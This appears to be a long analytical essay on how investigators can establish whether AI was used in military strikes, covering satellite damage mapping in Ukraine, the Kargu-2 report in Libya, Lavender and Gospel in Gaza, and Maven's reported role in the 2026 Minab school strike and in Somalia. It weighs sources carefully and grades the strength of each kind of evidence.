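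Investigators can avoid some of this bias by starting from the wreckage, as Army specialists did with Iraqi tanks in 1991. A random sample of wrecks can show what share drones destroyed, regardless of who filmed the strikes, but not how many drones missed. Only complete flight records can show that, and armies rarely publish them.

### Mapping damage by radar

Satellites photograph whole regions whether or not anyone there wants publicity, which removes one kind of selection bias. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) uses free radar images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud. The satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, which usually change when a building collapses.

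The team compared successive three-month periods with 2020, which they treated as a normal year. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, on damage that analysts at UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, had marked on detailed photographs. The program gives each 10-metre square a damage score between 0 and 1. The team then overlaid the scores on a map of building outlines.

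They tested it on places it had not seen in training, using images from before the invasion as the undamaged cases. The result depends on how high a score must be to count as damage.

| Score needed | Alerts that were correct | Damaged places found | Undamaged places wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 85% | 22% |
| 0.655 | 90% | 46.5% | 2.7% |

An older method, which applies a statistical test to each pixel's echoes before and after, found 76% of the damaged places in the same test. Dietrich and colleagues' version is better, but it misses small buildings and wrongly labels some farm fields as ruins. They recommend it for deciding where people should look more closely.

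As with tank-recognition software, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common real cases are. The published rates imply that about 35% of the test cases were damaged. In a town where 50 of 1,000 buildings were damaged, the stricter setting would find about 23 of the damaged buildings and wrongly flag about 26 others, so fewer than half of its alerts would be correct.

This weakens the study's main estimate, that more than 400,000 buildings, or 2.7% of all buildings in Ukraine, were probably damaged in the first two years of the war. The false alarm rate in the test is high enough to produce that number even if no buildings were damaged. The real rate was probably lower, because the test took the highest score among nine neighbouring squares and the map shows much less damage in the west than in the east. Around Bakhmut, the map shows 42.6% of buildings as damaged, far too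 many to be explained by false alarms. The map is therefore good evidence of where the destruction was concentrated, but not of the national total.

### Fakes and missing pictures

Fabricated images became a bigger problem in 2025. During the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan that May, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Somebody had altered footage of a 2024 press conference and added a false voice, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Social media users also passed off footage of the 2020 Beirut port explosion and clips from the video game Arma 3 as scenes from the fighting.

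Investigators can expose the Beirut film by geolocation, but not the spokesman's altered speech, because he really had sat in that room. To expose an altered speech, they need to find the original recording. They also had to trace the false claims about Minab to their source. On 1 March a screenshot spread in which the IRGC supposedly confessed to bombing the school by mistake. It came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel, not Iranian state media.

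AI-generated strike videos from the Iran war had recognisable flaws. NPR noted in March that they seldom showed details of a specific place unless it was a famous landmark, and that their missiles often broke the laws of physics. The Minab clip did show such details, including the sign at a clinic entrance, and they matched the compound. But image generators keep improving, and a forger can consult the same maps as an investigator. Checking whether shadows, satellite images and footage from several cameras agree is more reliable than looking for visual mistakes.

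Satellite images became harder to get just as investigators needed them more. After the Iran war began, Planet delayed its pictures of the region by four days, then by two weeks. Planet and its competitor Vantor said that no government had ordered these first limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April, Planet began indefinitely withholding images taken since 9 March at the US government's request, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026).

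Planet's stated reason was that adversaries could use the pictures to attack the United States and its allies. That is plausible, since Iran could use them to see where its missiles had landed. But journalists were also using such pictures to investigate strikes by the government that made the request, and both companies hold large federal contracts. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Hegseth saying that "open source is not the place" to determine what happened in Minab.

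Free European satellite images are also being released more slowly. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, examined when Sentinel satellite images became available and found 24-hour delays over four regions. The EU had announced only the delay over the Gulf of Oman, and two weeks later it withdrew that decision from its public record but kept the delay. The delay over Gaza began on 28 March 2026, and an EU spokesperson attributed it to the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours.

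A one-day delay in releasing satellite images is a nuisance, but an indefinite delay can leave a question open for years. In the article that GIJN republished, Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said Planet's delay mainly affected how certain investigators could be early on. They can still use older images to work out where a video was filmed, but not to confirm fresh damage. A forecast whose resolution depends on open-source confirmation should therefore allow months for it and specify how the forecast will resolve if the images never become public.

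## How to establish whether AI was used in a strike

Footage can show that a missile hit a building, and often which missile it was, but it can't show who or what chose the building. An analyst may have studied the target for six months, or software may have proposed it that morning. Video of a drone strike can also look the same whether a pilot steered the drone by hand or software steered it over the last 500 metres.

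The evidence available to investigators depends on where the software ran. If it ran inside the weapon, some trace may survive in the wreckage. If it ran in a headquarters, the only evidence is computer records, which armies keep secret, and the memories of the people who worked there.

### One paragraph about Libya

In March 2021 the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published a report of more than 500 pages. One paragraph described fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the Tripoli government drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring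 data connectivity" with an operator.

The panel did not write that a machine had killed people on its own initiative, though the paragraph became famous as the first report of this. The "or" makes it unclear which weapons did the hunting, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator. "Programmed to" describes what the drone could do. The panel had evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, which was all it needed for its work on the embargo. It published no flight logs or recovered software, and gave no date, place or casualty for an autonomous attack.

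In late May 2021, a *New Scientist* headline reported that drones "may have" attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time. Days later, the *New York Post* reported that a single killer drone had hunted down a human target without being told to. The *Post* had dropped the "may" and turned a general description of several weapons into one event.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told *Nikkei Asia* that June that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had an incentive to say this, because a reputation for selling killer robots could lose it export orders. Its earlier marketing had stressed the drone's machine learning and autonomous modes. The denial and the marketing could both be accurate if the operator picks the target and the software only follows it, which is ordinary terminal guidance. Without the drone's records, nobody can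 say which mode it was in.

### Chips in the wreckage

Wreckage seems more objective than a written report. Ukrainian specialists who dismantled Russian Lancet attack drones reported finding a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer built to run image-recognition software. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U, a newer Russian drone with a more powerful Jetson Orin module, could search for and select targets by itself. The same month a Ukrainian general described a Shahed-type long-range drone with a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera. Ukrainian officials have a motive to publicise these finds because they want to show that Western chips still reach Russia, but others can check the finds using photographs of part numbers.

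A Jetson module proves capacity, meaning that the drone could run AI software. It does not prove that it did. The same computer can do at least four jobs:

- stabilise or compress the video sent to the pilot;
- navigate without satellites, by comparing the ground with stored images;
- follow a target that the pilot has marked;
- find and choose a target without a pilot.

Only the last makes the drone an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, and the first needs no AI. Nvidia sells these modules for robots and industrial cameras, and a designer may fit one for navigation and add target recognition later or not at all.

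The drone computers that specialists examine are also a biased sample. A drone that hits its target usually destroys its own electronics, so most of these computers come from drones that did not complete a strike because they were jammed, were shot down or failed to explode.

Memory chips from the wreckage may provide stronger evidence, such as the recognition software itself, a list of the objects it was trained to find, or a log of when it switched on. A drone with no working radio link that hits a moving vehicle almost certainly tracked it by software, because nobody could have steered it and stored coordinates would have been out of date. Some Lancet videos appeared to show a message that the system had locked on to the target. Such a message is better evidence of use than a processor, since it shows that tracking software was running during an attack, though a person may still have chosen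 the target.

### Israeli officers on Lavender and Gospel

Software used in a headquarters leaves no physical trace at the strike site, and most of what the public knows about Israel's systems came first from people who used them. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender, which scored Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

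One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, roughly 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The officers also said commanders had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

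The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army disputed what Lavender was for and how carefully people checked its output, but did not deny that the system existed.

Anonymous testimony gathered by one journalist has obvious weaknesses. Soldiers who took part in killing civilians may prefer to blame a machine or their commanders. But these officers were also describing their own carelessness, and later evidence supports much of their account:

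- In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, before the war, an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members. That is hard to square with the army's denial.
- In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported, from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order on the war's first day let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. This confirms the limit the officers described, but not Lavender's role.
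- The same month *The Washington Post* published its own account of how the army used Gospel and Lavender to refill its list of targets.

Gospel needed less corroboration because the army had advertised it. In November 2023 the army's website described using the system to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said before the war that an AI-supported targeting unit produced 100 targets a day in 2021, compared with the 50 a year that people had once found in Gaza. Those statements were boasts, so the numbers may be inflated, but an army has little reason to claim a system it doesn't have.

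None of this evidence connects either system to a particular strike, and a family whose house the air force destroyed still can't learn whether Lavender had listed someone in the house.

### How Maven's use became public

American use of Maven became known mostly through documents and officials. A Pentagon memo set up the project in April 2017, and *Gizmodo* revealed in 2018 that Google was helping with it. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. Such documents show that the software exists, but not whether anyone used it in a given attack.

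The strongest disclosure came from a named official, Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer. She told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped identify targets for the American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February, which hit more than 85 targets. Moore said that people checked every step. She also said that in an exercise, software that recommended an order of attack or a weapon often did worse than people. That admission makes the rest of her account more credible, but she did not say how many of the targets computer vision found.

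In the Iran war, officials at first disclosed less than they had before. Cooper named no system in March, but five people told reporters that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Arms Control Association reported that by May senior officials were saying Maven had helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an internal memo that would make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with long-term funding. Permanent programmes appear in budget documents, so outsiders should find it easier to follow Maven's cost than its role in any one strike.

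### What investigators established about Minab

Whether AI was used matters most in the case of the school in Minab, and every kind of evidence except the software's records bears on that case.

Airwars (2026) identified by name 157 people killed on 28 February, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April, down from an earlier 168. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Airwars counted at least two missiles, while Just Security counted three on the compound. Two hits on the same building make it unlikely that a missile meant for the neighbouring naval base went astray.

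On 11 March The New York Times (2026), citing American officials and others familiar with the findings, reported that the military's preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible for the strike. According to the inquiry, CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which still coded the school as a military target. The building had once belonged to the base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

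Officials told the *Times* that investigators had asked whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. They suspected a common human error. On 18 March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* made the same case, citing its own sources. It pointed out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.

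The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes years before the Minab school strike, but that the note never reached the targeting system. In July three sources told CNN that staff had also bypassed repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, one piece of software flagged the problem and people overrode it.

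The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that the Americans had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The March accounts do not include this detail. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because the attackers knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly. The Reuters story does not mention AI.

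A false report about a commander and an old label on the building are different errors, though the label would have made the report easier to believe. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) says the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it assessed American intelligence without American help.

Bloomberg published its investigation a few days later, citing people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its main points. Military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly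 to staff cuts. ProPublica had reported that CENTCOM's team of such specialists was cut from ten to one, with "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran campaign.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but O'Connor found them still unpublished in late November.

- **March.** The military opened a formal investigation after the preliminary assessment, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside CENTCOM.
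- **April.** The general submitted a first version, which CENTCOM then held, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent.
- **19 May.** Cooper said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.
- **June.** President Trump, citing an investigation, said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.
- **July.** An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Lawmakers demanded the findings. Three days later CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike.
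- **October.** Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by the 26th. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

The delay is weak evidence about whether AI was used, because a government has reason to hold back a report that documents the killing of 123 children, whatever software its staff used.

### Three claims that people run together

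Three claims about the Minab strike can all be true at once: AI chose the school, the data was old, and a human approved it. Newspaper accounts often treat them as competing explanations, but the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff used outdated data | Preliminary inquiry, satellite images, several groups of sources | Near certain |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's sources inside the review | Probable |
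| A person approved the strike | Standard procedure, officials' statements, Bloomberg's account | Near certain |
| Without Maven, the strike would not have happened | None published | Undecided |

The best-supported claim is that the data was outdated. Officials admitted this, and anyone can examine the satellite images that contradict the DIA's label.

Fewer people support the claim that Maven recommended the target. The March statements that AI was an unlikely cause do not contradict this claim, because a system can propose a target without being the reason it was wrong. The two sets of sources also have opposite motives, since officials who want to expand Maven would rather blame a database, while officers who approved the target would rather blame Maven.

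"Recommended" could also mean very different things. Maven may have listed every building the DIA had labelled as an IRGC facility, as an ordinary database search would. It may have ranked those buildings by importance, or drawn a conclusion from several streams of intelligence. The *Times* wrote that Claude, the language model inside Maven, does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder repeated reports that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If the software only returned an old label, the main failure would be in record-keeping. If it raised the school's priority, its part in the strike would be much larger.

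A person almost certainly approved the strike, but that establishes less than officials imply. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, but he was giving an opinion. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval may not amount to human control when software shortens the time for checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the approver is shown the same outdated label that the software used, the approval adds very little information.

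Nobody outside the inquiry can yet say whether Maven made the strike more likely. The school was next to a naval base that planners had ample reason to attack, and it carried a military label before any software proposed it. In the Kosovo war, American planners bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of old maps, with no AI involved. But staff who handle a target list in minutes have less time to check it. Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. CENTCOM has reportedly responded by using more AI to verify intelligence, though the account in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) is thin.

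### A scale of proof

The grades below rank evidence that AI was used, from weakest to strongest. Each grade applies to a specific claim, so one system can have different grades for a whole campaign and for a single strike.

| Grade | What investigators have | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only | Images of a hit | Most published strike videos; Lavender or Gospel in any single named strike |
| Capacity | A weapon that could have used AI | Kargu-2 in Libya; Lancet, V2U and Shahed-type drones |
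| Reported use | Unnamed insiders, without published records | Maven's recommendation of the Minab school |
| Corroborated use | Insiders, supported by separate evidence | Lavender in the Gaza campaign |
| Acknowledged use | A statement on the record by the force itself | Gospel in the Gaza campaign; Maven in the strikes of 2 February 2024 |
| Recorded use | Logs that outsiders can examine, showing what the software proposed and what people did with it | None of these cases |

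Repeating a claim does not raise its evidence grade. Dozens of articles about the Kargu-2 rely on one paragraph in a UN report, and much of the later coverage of Maven and Minab relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

If a force acknowledges using AI, it probably did, but the acknowledgement is poor evidence of how much the AI mattered. If the Pentagon publishes its inquiry and names Maven, the Minab claim would count as acknowledged use. It would count as recorded use only if the report also showed when the school was added to Maven's list, what data put it there, and what each reviewer saw before approving it.

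## What AI targeting changed in Somalia and Iran

A log could show that Maven proposed a target, but finding out whether this changed the campaign requires a comparison. In Somalia, investigators have compared the years before and after Maven arrived. For Iran, the closest comparisons are the American-led air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

### Somalia before and after Maven

According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the Maven software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. In the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting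 more accurate. The counts below come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row shows deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
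| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from deadlier ones. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be noise. If the fractions mean 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in four.

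The death counts depend on which reports Airwars accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths, based on reports that Airwars graded "fair" or American forces confirmed. The investigation's minimum is 104 for just four of those years. Airwars may have upgraded some reports since, or the investigation may include weaker ones. American forces had confirmed five deaths in the whole campaign. Some deaths probably go unrecorded because the militant group al-Shabaab makes the phone company suspend service in rural areas, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

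### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The new rules were looser, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi names all these changes as contributing factors. The Intercept (2025) had already linked the looser rules to a tripling of attacks in Somalia, and noted that civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

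The rules were loosened about eight months before Maven arrived, so part of their effect falls in the "before" period. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, declared 35 strikes in 2017, more than twice the number in 2016, and Maven was there only for the last month of 2017. Researchers could test whether the rules or Maven better explain the increase by moving the dividing line from December to March. If the jump in strikes is sharper in March, the looser rules are the better explanation.

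The looser rules could also hide a benefit of the software. As a hypothetical example, if the rules alone had doubled deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.78, and Maven had then cut that figure by a third, the result would be the 0.52 that Airwars found. The same rise could have occurred if Maven had no effect or made matters worse, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which happened.

The military classifies which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Manson's book reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, since their developers first trained them on drone footage from there. But software that inaccurate is unlikely to have found most of the additional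 targets.

People could also make fatal mistakes without AI. The Pulitzer Center describes a strike under the loosened rules in which an American task force mistook a woman and child for an adult man and killed both. A looser standard of certainty would produce more such errors whatever software the military used.

One attack in Syria has a much clearer link to Maven than anyone has shown for the Minab school. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Manson, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If the observers had missed the vehicle,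 the attack might well not have happened without the software. But this is one incident, and the account of Maven's role comes from one book.

In response to the investigation, Palantir said Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and protecting civilians. Its statement contained no figures for Somalia, and the article included no reply from the Pentagon.

The Somali figures are not enough to determine whether Maven caused or prevented deaths. But they weaken the claim that AI targeting by itself makes a campaign safer, because civilian deaths more than tripled in one of the first places the military used it. The increase is less surprising given that the military wanted Maven to find more targets and process them faster. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

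A similar study of today's Maven would have less data, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By the end of November 2026, it had declared at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from the American side. General Caine gave it at a briefing on 2 March and said that Israel had separately attacked hundreds more, according to the Department of War transcript. Later totals come mostly from a series of one-page tallies. An early one, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), covers the first 13 days. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported another CENTCOM total on 24 March.

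O'Connor writes that the count reached 13,000 by the one-month mark. CENTCOM listed more than 11,000 on 28 March, and in the tallies cited here it first listed 13,000 on 6 April, the 38th day.

| Date | Targets struck so far | Rough daily average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000+ | – |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | 420 |
| 24 March | 9,000+ | 250 |
| 28 March | 11,000+ | 500 |
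| 6 April | 13,000+ | 220 |

The totals are rounded, so averages over short periods are imprecise. After the first day, the average was about 320 targets a day for the next 37 days, a third of the first day's rate.

CENTCOM does not define "target" in its tallies, so one target could be a single launcher or a large headquarters. A bomb that missed the important part of a building might still count toward the total.

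### The pace in 1991 and 2003

Admiral Cooper called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The claim is hard to check because public figures from the earlier wars mostly count sorties, or flights by individual aircraft.

| | Iraq, 1991 | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
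|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | US Air Force fighters, bombers and attack aircraft | All coalition aircraft except helicopters | American "combat flights" |
| Flights | 38,000 in 43 days | 41,404 in about a month | 11,000+ in 29 days |
| Flights per day | About 880 | About 1,400 | About 380 |

The 1991 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine and the 2003 total from Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003). Both earlier campaigns involved far more flying each day. The 2003 total includes support aircraft such as tankers, but CENTCOM doesn't say whether "combat flights" include them.

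On 21 March 2003, coalition aircraft flew nearly 2,000 sorties, including nearly 1,000 strike sorties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). They used only precision-guided munitions. If each strike sortie hit one target, the first day in Iran had about as many targets as that day, not twice as many, but Cooper's comparison may be right if several aircraft often attacked the same target.

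The 2003 campaign also hit many targets that planners had not chosen beforehand. *Coalition Air Forces Fly 1,500 Missions March 26* (Garamone, 2003) reports that coalition aircraft made about 600 strikes on 26 March, only about 100 of them planned. Most of the rest hit units of Iraq's Republican Guard. Staff and pilots therefore handled some 500 unplanned strikes in a day without anything like today's Maven, though large army formations are easier to find than a missile launcher hidden in a tunnel.

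The Iran campaign looks more efficient by one measure. CENTCOM's totals work out at roughly one target per combat flight, compared with 0.4 strikes per sortie on 26 March 2003. But Tomahawks, ground-launched rockets and one-way attack drones hit some of the Iranian targets without a combat flight. Modern aircraft can also carry many small guided bombs and aim each at a different point. Either could explain the gain even if staff had chosen every target by hand.

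### Aircraft, target lists and software

A force can strike no more targets in a day than its staff have ready, and no more than its aircraft, ships and launchers can attack. Software like Maven raises only the first limit.

Suppose a force can attack 350 targets a day, and its staff can prepare 200 a day without AI or 1,000 with it. AI raises the number of targets attacked each day from 200 to 350, a 75% gain, even though preparation is five times faster. If planners had prepared 1,000 targets before the war, AI would not increase the number attacked on the first day.

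That is close to the situation on 28 February. Caine said that the military had spent 30 days moving hundreds of fighters, dozens of tankers and two carrier strike groups into position, and that the opening attacks struck hundreds of "pre-planned targets". Defense One's list of initial targets was mostly headquarters, missile sites, air defences, communications and ships, many of which are large and don't move. Maven may have helped to build the target list before the war, but the first day's total is poor evidence of how much it helped.

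The following weeks are better evidence of AI's effect, because staff had to find and check new targets as the prepared list shrank, while still supporting hundreds of strikes a day. CSET cites media reports that Maven was key to sustaining this pace. That is plausible, and the software may well have let far fewer people do the work. But CENTCOM has not published how many targets Maven proposed, or how long staff took to process targets in earlier campaigns.

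By July the limit had changed again, this time to the supply of targets. Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. O'Connor points out that Air Force general Curtis LeMay made similar remarks about Korea, as did Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. Commanders ran short of targets long before AI, and faster targeting software uses up a list sooner.

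### The war nine months on

Hegseth said on 2 March that the US goals were to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure that Iran never had nuclear weapons. CENTCOM's tallies come closest to measuring success against the navy. They list more than 90 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed after 13 days and more than 155 by 6 April, but do not separate the damaged from the destroyed.

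In June, Turse's *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (2026) found that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals. Four days later, Turse's *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (2026) described a return to the prewar situation, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal. Both articles appeared in The Intercept, which has consistently criticized the war, but anyone can easily check whether the strait is open.

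By late November, O'Connor described the strait as effectively blockaded, with Iran attacking the few tankers that still tried to pass. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son had replaced him. Iran was also still attacking American forces, though not steadily. According to a Rudaw headline of 18 November, Iran had claimed its first strike on an American base in Kuwait in nearly three months. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections, an admission that is more credible because it was against their interest.

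A forecast made in February of whether the strait would be open after the American campaign would have been right in June and wrong in November, or the reverse. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from the number of targets, which had passed 13,000 by early April.

Better damage assessments might explain why the strikes achieved so little. If most strikes destroyed their targets, the Americans probably chose the wrong targets or expected too much from bombing. If many did not, the software may still have directed aircraft to the right places. In 1991 analysts assessed damage at fewer than half of the strategic targets GAO later studied, and CENTCOM's public tallies from the Iran war don't include damage assessments.

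### How much credit or blame AI deserves

The strongest argument for Maven is that it may speed up strike approval enough to hit targets that move. If a missile crew fires and drives away within 30 minutes, a staff that needs two hours to approve a strike won't hit the launcher, but one that needs ten minutes sometimes will. In a March video that DefenseScoop reported, Cooper said AI tools let American leaders make better decisions before the enemy can react. If that held for strikes on launchers, the software may have been valuable even though Iran is still fighting, because without it Iran might have fired many more missiles and killed many more people.

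Testing it would require knowing how long Iranian launchers stayed in place, how quickly the Americans struck them, and how many survived. A fall in Iranian launches would not be enough evidence, since Iran might have been saving missiles for later.

The war's outcome is also weak evidence against the software. In August, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argued that strategic air power had failed yet again against Iran, even with AI's help. If bombing alone seldom makes a government give in, the campaign would probably have disappointed with or without Maven. Bombing sometimes works, though. Yugoslavia withdrew its army from Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of bombing, although fear of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support may also have contributed.

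Feldstein argues that an excessive focus on the number of targets struck has made a meaningful victory harder to achieve. A commander who can impress the president with 500 strikes a day may feel less pressure to explain how those strikes will reopen a strait. Fast targeting could plausibly do harm in this way even when each strike is accurate. But generals counted bombs and sorties in earlier wars too, so it would be hard to show that AI made the habit worse.

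The same software may have produced both the speed of the campaign and the reported errors at Minab. The Washington Institute treats the war as proof that AI can shorten the time from finding a target to striking it, and warns that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. Questioning recommendations would offset some of the gain in speed, so figures for speed or errors alone give an incomplete measure of performance.

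### Why a working system may change little

Steckler (2026) offers a broader explanation in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in August. It examines eight bottlenecks in the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence technology companies and universities.

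The obstacles include habits formed over decades of American military superiority, slow political and bureaucratic procedures, and a weakened industrial base. Building drones in very large numbers would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. Even with enough drones, the military would have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply chains to get full value from them. Krepinevich made much the same point about new technology in 1992.

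Steckler finds that the American military mostly uses AI for narrow jobs, such as helping people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. In Iran this greatly increased the speed and scale of strikes, but it neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. The stages of an air campaign help to explain how both can be true:

| Stage | What usually limits it | Effect of faster target selection |
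|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking targets | Staff time and the quality of data | Large |
| Striking them | Aircraft, tankers and weapons | None, unless aircraft were waiting for targets |
| Assessing the damage | Images and analysts | More strikes to assess |
| Turning damage into a political result | War aims and the enemy's willingness to endure | Small |

The paper explains drones better than it explains Maven. Steckler argues that the difficulties with drones apply to military AI in general, but accepts that software-only tools are simpler to build and spread. Maven had more than 100,000 users by 2026, so slow adoption cannot be the main reason it did not win the war in Iran. The more relevant obstacles are those that remain after adoption, such as fitting a tool into an organisation that still plans and fights in the old way.

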